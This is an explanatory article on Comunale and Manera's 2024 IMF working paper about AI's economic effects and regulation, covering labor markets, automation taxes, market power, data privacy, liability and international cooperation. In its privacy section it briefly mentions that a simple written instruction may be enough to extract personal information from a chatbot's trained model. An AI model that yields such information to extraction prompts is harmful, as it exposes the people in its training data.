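# Comunale and Manera's 2024 IMF working paper on AI: its policy conclusions and reception

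## The working paper and its three conclusions

*The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI* is a 69-page review by Mariarosaria Comunale and Andrea Manera, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which published it on March 22, 2024. It covers economic research on how AI affects jobs, wages, productivity and growth, as well as the rules governments were writing for it. It includes information up to March 13, 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act.

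The review belongs to the IMF's series of working papers, which present research in progress and invite comment. Its views are the authors' own and not necessarily the IMF's, so it is inaccurate to cite its conclusions as IMF recommendations. Before the review, Manera had written about taxes and automation with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the economists whose model underlies much of it, and Comunale had co-written an IMF study of how governments might respond to machines that replace workers.

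Comunale and Manera use "AI" to mean both older machine learning, used for prediction and image recognition, and the generative systems that spread after late 2022. The difference matters throughout, because nearly all the evidence from firms predates generative AI.

### The task framework

Most of the studies in the review use some version of the task framework, which models production as a set of tasks, each done by workers or machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of a shirt, which someone has to design, spin, weave, dye, market and sell. When a new technology lets machines take over more of these tasks, workers lose that work, an effect called displacement. Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows, and with it the demand for labor in the remaining tasks. Total demand for labor rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

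This condition can be demanding. Total pay equals the value of output multiplied by labor's share of it, and in the simplest version of the model labor's share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60% of the tasks and output is worth 100, so total pay is 60. If machines take over another 5% of all tasks, labor's share falls to 55%, and pay stays at 60 only if output rises to about 109. If output rises by less, workers as a group earn less even though the economy is richer. For this reason Acemoglu and Restrepo reject the idea that whatever raises productivity must also raise demand for labor. They worry most about machines that are only slightly better than the cheap workers they replace.

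New tasks can replace lost work. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 occurred in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. Comunale and Manera focus on displacement and productivity, and mention new kinds of work mainly when discussing skills.

### Why exposure does not predict job losses

To apply the framework to AI, researchers first estimate task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do. Eloundou and colleagues (2023), cited in the review, estimate that up to 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models, and that 19% have at least half. Exposure is highest in well-paid professional jobs, whereas industrial robots mostly displaced blue-collar workers.

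Such exposure figures do not distinguish workers whom AI replaces from those it helps, so they are not forecasts of unemployment. Some studies nevertheless treat exposure as potential displacement. Separating the two groups requires a measure of complementarity, the degree to which AI makes a worker more productive instead of replacing the worker. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023), whose results Comunale and Manera report, tried to separate them. They estimated that in high-income countries 5.5% of employment was at risk of automation and 13.4% could be helped by AI. In low-income countries the figures were 0.4% and 10.4%. The IMF's January 2024 note on AI and work also adjusts exposure for complementarity.

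Whether a task is automated also depends on cost. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) asked which exposed computer-vision tasks US businesses would save money by automating. Only 23% of exposed jobs had at least one such task, and the wages involved came to 0.4% of the non-farm total. These figures reflect prices at the time and would rise if AI became cheaper. Finally, the framework implies that a firm that automates part of a job may sell more and therefore need more people for the rest.

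### Takeaway one: the effects are uncertain

Comunale and Manera conclude that AI will affect much of the economy, but that the evidence does not settle the size or direction of its effects. On jobs, they cite Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022), who found that US establishments advertising for AI skills cut their other vacancies, but who detected no effect on the economy as a whole. In 100 case studies in eight countries by Milanez (2023), only 23% of the firms reported fewer jobs among the affected workers, and those firms moved people to other tasks.

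On productivity, the authors' headline figure is that firms adopting AI see sales per worker rise by between 0 and 6.8%. The range comes from three studies, and they do not measure quite the same thing:

- Babina and colleagues (2024) found no increase among US firms that invested in AI staff.
- Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2022) found 4.4%.
- Alderucci and colleagues (2021) found 6.8%, but for firms that invent AI, which they identified from patents.

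The top of the range is thus not really a finding about adopters, and without it the range ends at 4.4%. Sales per worker is also a doubtful measure of productivity. In *Automation*, a survey Comunale and Manera rely on for the task framework, Restrepo (2023) warns that a rise in a firm's sales per worker relative to a competitor paying the same wages shows that the firm uses more capital or skill per worker, not that it has become more productive. Gains at one firm also do not necessarily add up to gains for the economy, since the firm may be taking business from its rivals. Comunale and Manera repeat this caution for robots but do not apply it to their AI range.

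For generative AI, Comunale and Manera had only experiments to draw on. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that it raised productivity in call centers, mostly among less experienced staff. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that it also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. In radiology, however, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving a case to a doctor assisted by AI was rarely the best option, because doctors gave too little weight to AI predictions that differed from their own beliefs. It is hard to estimate the effect on a whole economy from three such settings.

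Comunale and Manera attribute the uncertainty mainly to missing data. They want data on which tasks go into each product, which of those tasks AI takes over or speeds up, and how much it saves. They point out that "Hand and Machine Labor", an 1899 study commissioned by the US Congress, recorded such details for mechanization. They also suggest that researchers replace exposure scores with lower and upper bounds on the share of employment that AI could displace. The lower bound would assume the greatest plausible complementarity, and the upper bound the least.

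Better data would help answer questions about jobs and firms, but might not settle the argument about growth. In *Artificial intelligence*, a review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026) still found estimates ranging from small gains to a complete transformation of the economy. They attribute this range largely to disagreement about whether AI mainly automates existing tasks or speeds up research itself, and records of how people work today can only partly answer that question.

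### Takeaway two: policy and research are partly disconnected

Comunale and Manera state this conclusion strongly in their abstract, writing that regulation has focused primarily on "topics not explored by the academic literature". Their review contradicts that wording. On competition, they discuss Varian's (2019) analysis of how access to data can protect large technology companies, and a model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2023) of firms that use AI to exploit consumers' weaknesses. On privacy, they cite Acemoglu's (2024) argument that the price of a person's data can fall to zero because companies can infer the same facts from other people's data. They also devote a subsection to the theory of AI regulation, including models of when to delay a risky technology and how to make developers pay for harm.

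In the body of the paper, the authors make a narrower version of the claim that is easier to defend. They write that, to their knowledge, *empirical* work is missing on economic questions that regulators care about. They name the effect of AI on market concentration, trade links in the AI supply chain, and intellectual property, including whether people will still have reason to create content. Even this version needs qualifying, because the review describes several measurements of algorithmic bias. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that a widely used health-care algorithm led to less care for Black patients because it used expected cost as a proxy for need. The authors place most work on ethics, privacy and safety outside economics, so the gap they have in mind is in the economics literature.

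Regulators, in turn, had mostly left alone jobs and productivity, the subjects economists had studied most. The main exception was the US executive order of October 2023, which called for a study of AI's effects on the labor market. Comunale and Manera suggest that regulators may avoid economic issues because the estimates are so uncertain. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

Some of the missing research has since appeared. In *AI and Productivity in Europe*, another IMF working paper, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) estimated that national and EU rules could together reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30%. The estimate assumes that regulation halves AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors it affects, so it is a scenario, not a measurement of the rules' effects. On market power, Le Quesne and colleagues describe several papers about whether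 the most capable AI models form a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve most cheaply. The arguments in those papers are based mostly on the costs of computing power, data and talent, and they do not fill the gap in measured effects.

### Takeaway three: rules differ widely and involve hard trade-offs

The comparison of countries supports this conclusion well, at least as a description of early 2024. The EU and Brazil favored ex-ante regulation, which classifies and checks AI systems by risk before harm occurs. The US relied on guidelines from separate agencies, China regulated public generative AI services and their content, and Japan and India preferred light regulation.

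Comunale and Manera attribute the differences to two trade-offs. Governments want to limit harm but fear that strict rules will keep their companies from gaining an early lead. They also fear that AI companies will invest where rules are looser, which could start a regulatory race to the bottom. Comunale and Manera recommend closer multilateral cooperation in response.

The explanation has less support than the description. Comunale and Manera introduce it with "we believe", and elsewhere in the paper they list the effect of regulation on where firms locate among the things economists do not yet know. If companies move little in response to AI rules, one of the two reasons for cooperation would be much weaker, though harm that crosses borders would remain a reason.

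### What the authors report and what they recommend

Most of the policies in the paper come from work that Comunale and Manera summarize. They make fewer requests of their own, and most of these concern knowledge.

| Policies the authors report from the literature | What the authors themselves ask for |
|---|---|
| More training by employers, including for workers not currently at risk | Task-level and sector-level data, including on productivity |
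| Tax changes, such as equal rates on labor and on equipment and algorithms | Research on economic questions that regulators face |
| Liability for developers and service providers when AI causes harm | Studies of how AI rules affect firms and sectors |
| Mandatory testing on part of the population before full release | Closer multilateral cooperation on AI development and regulation |

The division between the columns is not exact. The proposal for equal tax rates builds on the paper that Manera wrote with Acemoglu and Restrepo, and Comunale helped develop a model in the same discussion that favors spending on education. Still, in the review Comunale and Manera present these as options from research and endorse none of them. They add that the labor-market proposals mainly address AI that replaces workers, an effect they consider unproven. In the part on regulation, they describe government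 action "without offering any legal assessment or advice".

### The July 2024 policy brief

Four months later, Comunale and Manera condensed the review into a policy brief for SUERF, a European network of central bankers, regulators, academics and financial practitioners. They extended their sources to mid-May 2024, updated their account of the EU's AI Act to reflect the law published in July, and added a call for research on how regulation affects labor agreements.

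The brief explains more clearly than the paper what a proper estimate would require. Economists would need to know how many tasks firms can profitably automate, how much that saves, how far AI helps workers in the tasks they keep, and how other factors of production respond. According to the authors, researchers had begun to study the first three, but nobody had studied the last.

They illustrate the resulting uncertainty with two figures for the gain in GDP over ten years, up to 15% in private-sector estimates and 0.7% in Acemoglu's. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Acemoglu's 0.7% is a gain in productivity, and GDP can grow by more than that if firms also invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the GDP estimate in the published version of Acemoglu's paper as 1.1 to 1.6%, which makes the difference roughly tenfold instead of twentyfold.

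Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gets the 0.7% by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the share of those that firms would find profitable to automate (23%, from Svanberg and colleagues), the average productivity effect (27%) and labor's share of costs (57%). *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same framework and arrives at about 20%. It replaces the 27% with 175%, on the assumption that models keep improving for ten years, and leaves the profitability share out of its final calculation. Putting the 23% back would cut the result to about 4.6%, but that share was estimated from the cost of computer vision in 2024 and may be far too low for later, cheaper systems.

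## Labor-market and tax policies

Uncertainty about how much work AI will replace makes it hard to choose policies for the people affected. Comunale and Manera report proposals on training and taxes, and list trade unions among the topics that need more study.

### Training

The training advice comes from a 2023 report by Lassebie for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Lassebie lists skills that AI is likely to make more valuable, including technical ones, such as programming and data science, and general ones, such as critical thinking, creative problem solving and mentoring. Lassebie suggests that employers provide more training and offer it to workers who do not currently seem vulnerable. This fits the evidence that exposure to AI is highest in professional jobs that retraining programs have rarely served.

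The evidence on which skills to teach is less clear. Borgonovi and colleagues (2023) conclude that companies hiring AI professionals will continue to want soft skills. But Copestake and colleagues (2023), who studied Indian job advertisements from 2010 to 2019, found that service establishments hiring for AI reduced their demand for analytical and complex communication skills. These establishments also posted fewer non-AI jobs and offered lower pay for them, while AI jobs paid 13 to 17% more than comparable ones. Both findings can be true because AI specialists are a small part of a company's staff. If the Indian pattern holds elsewhere, though, courses in analysis and communication could prepare ordinary office workers for jobs that employers advertise less often.

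Comunale and Manera do not discuss whether training works. In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, an IMF staff discussion note on taxes and public spending, Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) cite US programs that trained people for a particular industry and raised their earnings by 14 to 38% in the following year. They are less confident about relying on employers. They argue that if people change jobs more often, training should be tied to the worker instead of the job, and other programs may have to replace employer training. Singapore, for example, gives all adults grants for training throughout their working lives.

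### The case against taxing labor more than machines

The review's main tax argument comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). It starts from effective tax rates, the share that tax takes after deductions. The paper puts the US rate on labor at 25.5 to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

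This gap can change a firm's decision. Suppose a task costs 95 with a worker and 100 with a machine, before any tax the firm pays.

| Tax rates | Cost with a worker | Cost with a machine | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 95 | 100 | Worker |
| 30% on labor, 5% on capital | 123.50 | 105 | Machine |
| 15% on both | 109.25 | 115 | Worker |

With the unequal rates, the firm saves 18.50 by automating, but the government loses 23.50 in tax and the economy as a whole spends 5 more on the same task. The firm would choose any machine costing less than about 117.60, even though the worker costs only 95.

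Machines that firms adopt only because of a tax advantage bring little or no gain in productivity. Firms automate the tasks with the largest savings first, so taxes can change the decision only where workers and machines cost about the same. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation". They add that employment is too low to begin with, because bargaining and other imperfections keep wages above what some people without jobs would accept. Replacing a worker therefore does society more harm than the firm takes into account.

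From these assumptions, they calculate that the best US tax rates would be 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital. Compared with the tax system of the 2010s, those rates would raise employment by 4.02% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%, but the overall welfare gain would be equivalent to only 0.38% of consumption.

In the model, the optimal tax rate is higher on capital than on labor. Comunale and Manera report a proposal for equal rates from a 2023 policy memo by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, who based it on the 2020 paper. Equal rates would bring taxes closer to the optimum without reaching it.

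If governments cannot change ordinary tax rates, Acemoglu and colleagues favor an additional 10.15% tax on machines used in tasks where people still have an advantage, which would raise employment by 1.14%. The tax would not apply to all robots, and their best policy often subsidizes machines in tasks that machines do much better. An automation tax would be unnecessary if the ordinary rates were optimal.

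### How firm the result is

The calculation depends heavily on how much investment falls when taxes on it rise. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1% increase in the share of returns investors keep after tax raises the supply of capital by 0.65%, about the same response as they assume for labor. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates of 6 to 14% for the same response, based on an earlier US tax change. Robert Hall suggested that if the supply of capital responded without limit, the best tax rate on capital would be around 10%. That is roughly the rate the paper reports for the 2010s, so only the later cut to 5% would look too generous. Zwick still had more confidence in the general direction of the results than in the numbers.

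There is also little direct evidence that taxes have caused automation, as Olivier Blanchard complained in the conference discussion of the paper. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) found that employment was 2% higher in US counties that benefited more from faster tax deductions for equipment than in counties that benefited less, while wages did not change. Cheaper equipment may therefore have created more work than it replaced, although Tuzel and Zhang (2019) found that firms responding to such incentives hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

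Other critics dispute the comparison itself. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* argues that US law favors capital when judged against an income tax, which also taxes the returns on savings, but disfavors it when judged against a consumption tax. It also says that building robots takes the labor of engineers, whom the tax system often treats less favorably than the workers whose jobs are at risk. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that counting the checkout jobs lost to self-service machines leaves out the useful work those employees can do instead.

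Comunale and Manera do not discuss any of these objections in their section on labor policy. They mention that the model assumes taxes have a limited effect on the supply of capital, but they do not give the value it uses for this effect or say how much the result depends on it.

### Robot taxes and education spending

The review discusses two IMF working papers alongside this argument. In the first, *For the Benefit of All*, Berg, Bounader and colleagues (2021) modeled machines that replace unskilled workers and raise the incomes of skilled workers and owners. Because these machines also make the economy much more productive, a robot tax lowers output in the long run, and its purpose is to share the gains. The review reports that the two largest welfare gains come from this tax and from raising taxes on capital income while cutting them on unskilled wages.

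Berg and colleagues find that the benefits of a robot tax exceed its costs when people strongly dislike inequality. They also find that, in the short to medium term, a tax on markups, the amount by which companies price above cost, does better than the other taxes because it counteracts monopoly power.

The second paper, by Berg, Buffie, Comunale and colleagues (2024), compares spending on education, spending on infrastructure and cuts in corporate tax. In an economy without "robot" capital, infrastructure and tax cuts bring more benefit than education. When the model includes such capital, education brings the most benefit, followed by infrastructure. The paper defines robot capital broadly, to include AI and computers, but assumes that it replaces low-skilled labor. Education probably ranks higher in this case because it moves people out of the group that machines replace and into the group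 that gains.

The models differ on robot taxes mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much the last machine installed adds to output. In the 2020 model it adds almost nothing and displaces a worker in an economy with too few jobs, so discouraging it makes the economy more efficient. In the 2021 model automation adds a great deal, and slowing it has a lasting cost. The models also differ in purpose. The 2020 model is designed to study employment and has only one type of worker, so it cannot show which workers gain, which is the subject of the 2021 model. The 2024 comparison does not settle the dispute, because a robot tax is not among the three policies it covers.

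All three studies come from the IMF or from one of the review's own authors, which makes for a narrow selection.

### Do the models fit AI?

Most of the studies in the review suggest that AI mainly affects highly skilled work. If so, the two IMF models fit AI poorly. Taxing machines that replace low-paid workers reduces inequality, but taxing software that replaces lawyers or analysts would protect people with above-average pay and might raise prices for everyone else. Brollo and colleagues point to a related problem with robots, which mostly replace middle-skilled workers. Taxing robots narrows the gap between the middle and the top but widens the one between the middle and the bottom, so the best policy could even be to subsidize them.

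The advantage of education in the 2024 model depends on low-skilled workers being the ones at risk. If AI replaces graduates instead, more years of conventional education may not protect people, and the type of education would matter more than the amount.

The 2020 model applies whichever workers AI replaces, but only if AI is just slightly cheaper than they are. In the earlier example, if the cost of the machine fell from 100 to 50, the firm would automate under either tax system, and automation would also lower the real cost of the task. Equal tax rates would save few jobs from AI that is much cheaper than people, which leaves the question of how to support those who lose their work.

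Comunale and Manera recognize part of this problem, warning that the proposals mainly concern AI that saves labor. Taxing AI that helps workers can harm them. Suppose, in another invented example, that software costing 100 lets an employee produce 110 more. With a 5% tax, it costs 105 and the firm buys it. At the common rate of 15%, which kept the worker's job in the first example, it costs 115, so the firm doesn't buy it and the employee goes without a useful tool.

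Training remains useful in either case. Kogan and colleagues (2023), cited in the review, modeled technology that replaces some tasks and helps with others. In almost every occupation the help made up for the lost tasks, yet workers still lost 4% of their earnings on average, because some could not use the new technology well and their existing skills lost value. Losses were 6 to 8% in more routine work, such as office administration, and about 2% in occupations such as management and engineering. The model assumes that the most exposed workers lose 10%, so its results are better evidence of who loses most than of how much they lose.

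### The IMF staff note on taxing AI

Unlike the review, the June 2024 note by Brollo and colleagues makes recommendations, which are their own and not the IMF's. They advise against a special tax on AI because it could slow productivity growth and would be hard to apply. Tax authorities would have to decide which software replaces people and which helps them, and the same program may do both. Companies could also relabel their assets or move them abroad. Zwick had made a similar point about the 2020 proposal, noting that existing US deductions had already created an industry of consultants who help companies reclassify parts of buildings as equipment.

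The advice is conditional. Brollo and colleagues simulated funding unemployment benefits with a temporary automation tax instead of a labor tax. The automation tax reduced unemployment but also lowered productivity, and therefore average wages. It made people worse off overall if workers could change jobs fairly easily, but better off if changing jobs was very difficult, even when the government placed no value on redistribution. Brollo and colleagues conclude that the case for taxing AI would become stronger if AI disrupted work more than past automation did.

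They recommend reviewing existing tax breaks instead of introducing a new tax. They compared the tax on software and computer hardware with the tax on buildings in 85 economies. Most taxed software and hardware more heavily than buildings, but some, including the US, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore, taxed them less. The US finding about automation therefore does not apply everywhere. They warn in the note that where software taxes are already high, those taxes may delay useful investment.

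The authors also want to strengthen taxes on capital income in general, including capital gains and unusually high profits. In advanced economies, average tax rates on labor and capital were similar in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on labor was almost 10 percentage points higher. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, governments that tax profits less than wages will lose revenue just as they need more of it to support workers. Taxing capital income is also more practical than taxing AI because governments don't have to identify which machines replace people.

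For displaced workers, the note suggests unemployment insurance that covers more people and lasts long enough for retraining. It also mentions wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. The authors do not yet favor unconditional payments to everyone, because job losses are not widespread and existing programs cost less, but they would consider them if much human work became unnecessary.

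### Bargaining over AI

Unions can also influence how employers use AI. Comunale and Manera describe agreements won by the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, and by the United Auto Workers. According to the review, the unions obtained a say in how AI is used and sought a share of the productivity gains, rather than trying to ban it.

Bargaining avoids one difficulty of an AI tax because the negotiators know the work and can treat tools that help workers differently from tools that replace them. But it directly protects only workers with a union strong enough to negotiate. The review reports no measurements of how the agreements affected jobs or pay, and it calls for more research instead of recommending this approach.

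Governments had done little to support such bargaining. The US executive order of October 2023 endorsed it in principle but left the details to non-binding guidance. The EU's AI Act, as Brollo and colleagues describe it, requires employers to notify workers and their representatives before introducing high-risk systems, which is weaker than a right to negotiate over them.

### Employment evidence since 2024

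Two large studies from 2025 provide some of the evidence on generative AI that the review lacked. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot adopters with non-adopters before and after the tools appeared, and also used differences in employers' policies. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation by 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

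In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records up to mid-2025 from the largest US payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. The study does not prove that AI was the cause, but the result also held when they excluded technology companies, which had cut hiring for other reasons.

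The studies are compatible because a company can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its current staff. Together they are evidence against large early losses for established workers, at least in these two countries, but the effect on new workers is much less certain. Neither study covers the more capable systems released since.

If AI's main effect is on hiring, several of the policies above would not reach the people affected. Employers do not train people they have not hired, and Brollo and colleagues note that unemployment insurance typically excludes people entering the labor market because they have not paid in for long enough.

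## Competition, data and international coordination of AI rules

The second half of the review covers rules for AI companies. Here Comunale and Manera mostly describe problems and summarize other researchers' solutions. Their own main recommendation is that countries cooperate more closely.

### Market power

Comunale and Manera consider the risk of monopoly moderate in computing power and model training, and potentially higher in chips and raw materials.

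Training a leading model takes many expensive chips, but a newcomer can rent them from a cloud provider. Data is harder to get, and large technology companies have an advantage because they collect it through their other businesses. This advantage shrinks as datasets grow, because more data mostly adds rare cases. Artificial data can also often replace real data with little loss. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, give customers another alternative. Comunale and Manera mention Koala and Alpaca, two university models from 2023 that did well on specialized tasks at low cost.

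Some of this reasoning is weak. Companies can rent chips instead of buying them, but a large training run is still expensive. Koala and Alpaca both started from a model that Meta had already trained, so they are evidence only that adapting an existing model is cheap. The authors also note that some abilities may appear only in models trained on very large amounts of data, which would favor companies that have it.

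The supply of chips is a concern because there are so few suppliers. According to the review, the Dutch company ASML holds exclusive patents on the tools for making the latest chips, Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95% of the market for AI chips, and China produced 98% of the world's primary gallium in 2022. Governments see AI as strategic and may restrict exports, so buyers face political risk as well as high prices.

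The ranking of the two risks has held up fairly well. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, reports that open models consistently catch up with the leading ones within months, while monopolies, duopolies or something close to them control several layers of the supply chain. The leading company also changes. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a new Google model first.

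Still, "moderate" may be too reassuring for model training. According to oiip, whether open models keep catching up depends on how well the leading companies can stop others from copying their models' abilities at lower cost. Those companies can also restrict access to their models, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos only to selected organizations. An open model that matches the products on sale may be much further behind such restricted models. The US industry is also more concentrated than the Chinese one, where, according to *China's AI Policies* (2026), the central government coordinates a more distributed group of companies.

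Comunale and Manera also discuss how companies might use AI against their customers. A seller that learns what each person is willing to pay can charge more, which mainly moves money from buyers to the seller. Steering people toward products that harm them is worse, because it makes society as a whole poorer. Pricing software might also keep prices high across competing companies. Comunale and Manera list investigations that US, EU and British authorities had opened into investments in AI developers, but do not propose a remedy.

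### The price of personal data

The review's main economic argument about data comes from Acemoglu. People differ in how much they value privacy, but their data overlaps, so a company can learn about someone who refuses to share by buying data from someone who doesn't mind.

Suppose an insurer would pay up to 40 to learn a person's genetic risk of an illness. Anna would not reveal hers for less than 60, so she doesn't sell. Her identical twin Beth would accept 5. The insurer buys Beth's data and also learns Anna's risk, because the twins have the same genes. Anna's data is now worth nothing to the insurer. She has lost privacy she valued at 60 and been paid nothing, while the insurer has gained only 40 from knowing her risk.

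The overlap is rarely so complete, and with less similar people the price would fall, but not to zero. But the example also shows why requiring consent may not be enough, because the insurer has Beth's consent and doesn't need Anna's.

### Privacy law and copyright

According to the review, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of personal data but does not explicitly cover AI models. It cites Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), who consider this gap a key weakness because attackers can extract information about people from a trained model. Comunale and Manera add that chatbots are especially vulnerable, since a simple written instruction may be enough to extract it. They note that the EU's AI Act bans uses that violate EU values, including privacy, but does not specifically address inferences about individuals from AI models.

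In early 2024, courts were deciding case by case whether developers may train models on copyrighted work and whether anyone owns what the models produce. A US judge had ruled that copyright requires a human author, but a Beijing court had protected AI-generated images because they reflected a person's intellectual effort. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over training, while the publisher Axel Springer had agreed to let OpenAI summarize its news.

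Comunale and Manera contradict themselves on copyright. They first write that, among the new rules, only the US executive order explicitly mentions it. Later they explain that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material, and that China's measures protect intellectual property.

Comunale and Manera propose no scheme of their own for governing data. They ask for better data for economic research, not for rules on who should control personal information or be paid for it.

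### EU, US and Chinese rules in March 2024

| | What the rules covered | Approach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, approved by Parliament but not yet in force | AI systems and general-purpose models | Bans on some uses, checks before release for high-risk systems, and disclosure for chatbots | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US: executive order of October 2023 | AI in general, with special duties for the most powerful models | Guidelines from separate agencies | Mandatory reporting of safety tests by some developers, but little else without new laws |
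| China: interim measures of August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Security assessments for services that can influence public opinion, and responsibility for content | Warnings, suspension of services and prosecution |

### Testing and liability

The review uses economic theory to judge such rules. The most detailed proposal it reports is in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, a developer decides how novel an algorithm should be. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to others is harder to predict.

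Suppose 99 people use a system that is worth 1,000 to them in total, and the developer charges them the full 1,000. The system also does 15 worth of harm to each user and to the developer, or 1,500 in total, so society loses 500. The developer counts only its own 15 of harm, so it releases the system and gains 985. For the same reason, if nobody can test the system first, developers choose more novelty than is good for society.

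One solution is to make developers pay for all the harm they cause. In the example, the developer would owe the users 1,485, which turns its gain of 985 into a loss of 500, the same as society's. But companies cannot pay unlimited damages. If the law caps payments at the developer's revenue, a company that releases an untested system keeps the profit when things go well but doesn't pay for all the harm when they go very badly.

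Mandatory testing on a small group removes that gamble by revealing the harm before full release. Capped liability is then enough to stop a harmful product. In the example, the developer would lose all 1,000 of its revenue and still suffer its own loss of 15, so it would withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that testing and limited liability together come close to the best outcome, falling short only when a system is safe enough that society would gain from releasing it immediately. Government approval based on test results is not enough in this model, because developers still choose too much novelty.

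Comunale and Manera summarize most of this correctly, but they write that society prefers less novelty than developers do, even when testing is possible. Guerreiro and colleagues find that society can prefer more, because testing and withdrawal make it safer to try unfamiliar ideas.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have since changed their recommendation. In a May 2026 version of the paper, they assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than regulators and that regulators cannot observe what developers believe. Making developers pay for harm then works poorly, because a company that expects little harm also expects to pay little. The best policy in this version is for a regulator to decide whether a system needs limited testing, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. This is close to the conditional approval they found insufficient in 2023. Approval alone failed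 in the earlier model because of the choice of novelty, which the new model omits.

The right policy therefore depends on what regulators know and on whether they can make companies pay. Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability works well when courts can enforce damages and developers understand the risks much better than regulators do. Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), whom the review also cites, prefer liability because checks before release favor large companies, which can afford the legal costs. Approval also requires someone to measure harms such as political polarization, which may not show up in a small test.

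### The case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that society should adopt a risky technology slowly while learning about its dangers, and speed up if it appears safe. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. If potential damage rises with productivity, a faster-growing technology calls for more caution.

The case for delaying AI adoption depends heavily on how people learn about the risks. Comunale and Manera say the risks become clear as sectors adopt the technology. But as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out in *Robust Technology Regulation*, learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not depend on what regulators or companies do. That makes waiting more attractive, because people learn about the risks even if adoption is delayed. If people learn mainly by using AI, delaying adoption also delays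 learning, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite research showing that faster adoption can then be better as long as it is reversible.

### The argument for cooperation

Comunale and Manera make two arguments for closer cooperation. The first is the danger of a race to the bottom, an idea they take from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019). Governments have an incentive to regulate less than they otherwise would because they hope to gain an early lead and fear losing companies.

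Suppose two countries have strict rules. If one loosens them, it attracts investment worth 10 from the other, but the added risk leaves each country 8 worse off. Overall, the first country gains 2 and the second loses 18. The second can reduce its loss to 16 by loosening its rules too, which brings the investment back but adds enough risk to leave both another 8 worse off. Each country has acted in its own interest, but both have lost 16, which they could have avoided by agreeing to keep the strict rules.

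If companies did not move, neither country in this example would gain by loosening its rules, and the review leaves open how much they do move. The review's description of the AI Act also suggests a limit to the race, since the Act applies to any company that supplies AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based. A company that moves abroad can avoid such rules only if it also gives up its European customers. Even so, a government might weaken its rules to help companies already based there. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, describes another route, in which companies operate under loose rules and share the profits with the places that offer those rules.

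The second argument is about timing. Each country can tighten its rules when problems appear if the harm from AI stays within national borders, but if serious harm crosses borders, Comunale and Manera warn, "there will be no time left for belated international cooperation". This argument is stronger because it does not depend on companies moving. However, it assumes the harm would be both fast and international, and they do not estimate how likely that is.

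Comunale and Manera cite theoretical work by Guerreiro and colleagues, who conclude that countries can reach the best outcome through their own testing and liability rules if harm remains local. In this theory, countries need to coordinate only when harm crosses borders or when they compete on taxes.

### What strict rules might cost

Governments need to know the economic cost of regulation to judge the trade-off, and the review identifies this as a gap in knowledge. Misch and colleagues estimate that regulation could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30% if it halves exposure to AI where it applies. This estimate combines three kinds of rules. The AI Act and national occupational licensing rules would each reduce the gains by around 15%, and privacy laws by 10%.

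The losses are small in absolute terms. In their main scenario, AI raises European productivity by 1.1% over five years, so a 30% cut to that gain is about a third of a percentage point, and the AI Act accounts for less than 0.2 points. Much of the loss comes from older rules, such as those that require a licensed professional to do certain work. If AI raised productivity far more than they assume, the same percentages would mean a much larger loss.

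Misch and colleagues chose the 50% reduction as an illustration and do not count the harm that the rules prevent. They also do not estimate whether companies leave Europe, which is the main unknown in the race-to-the-bottom argument.

### Obstacles to an agreement

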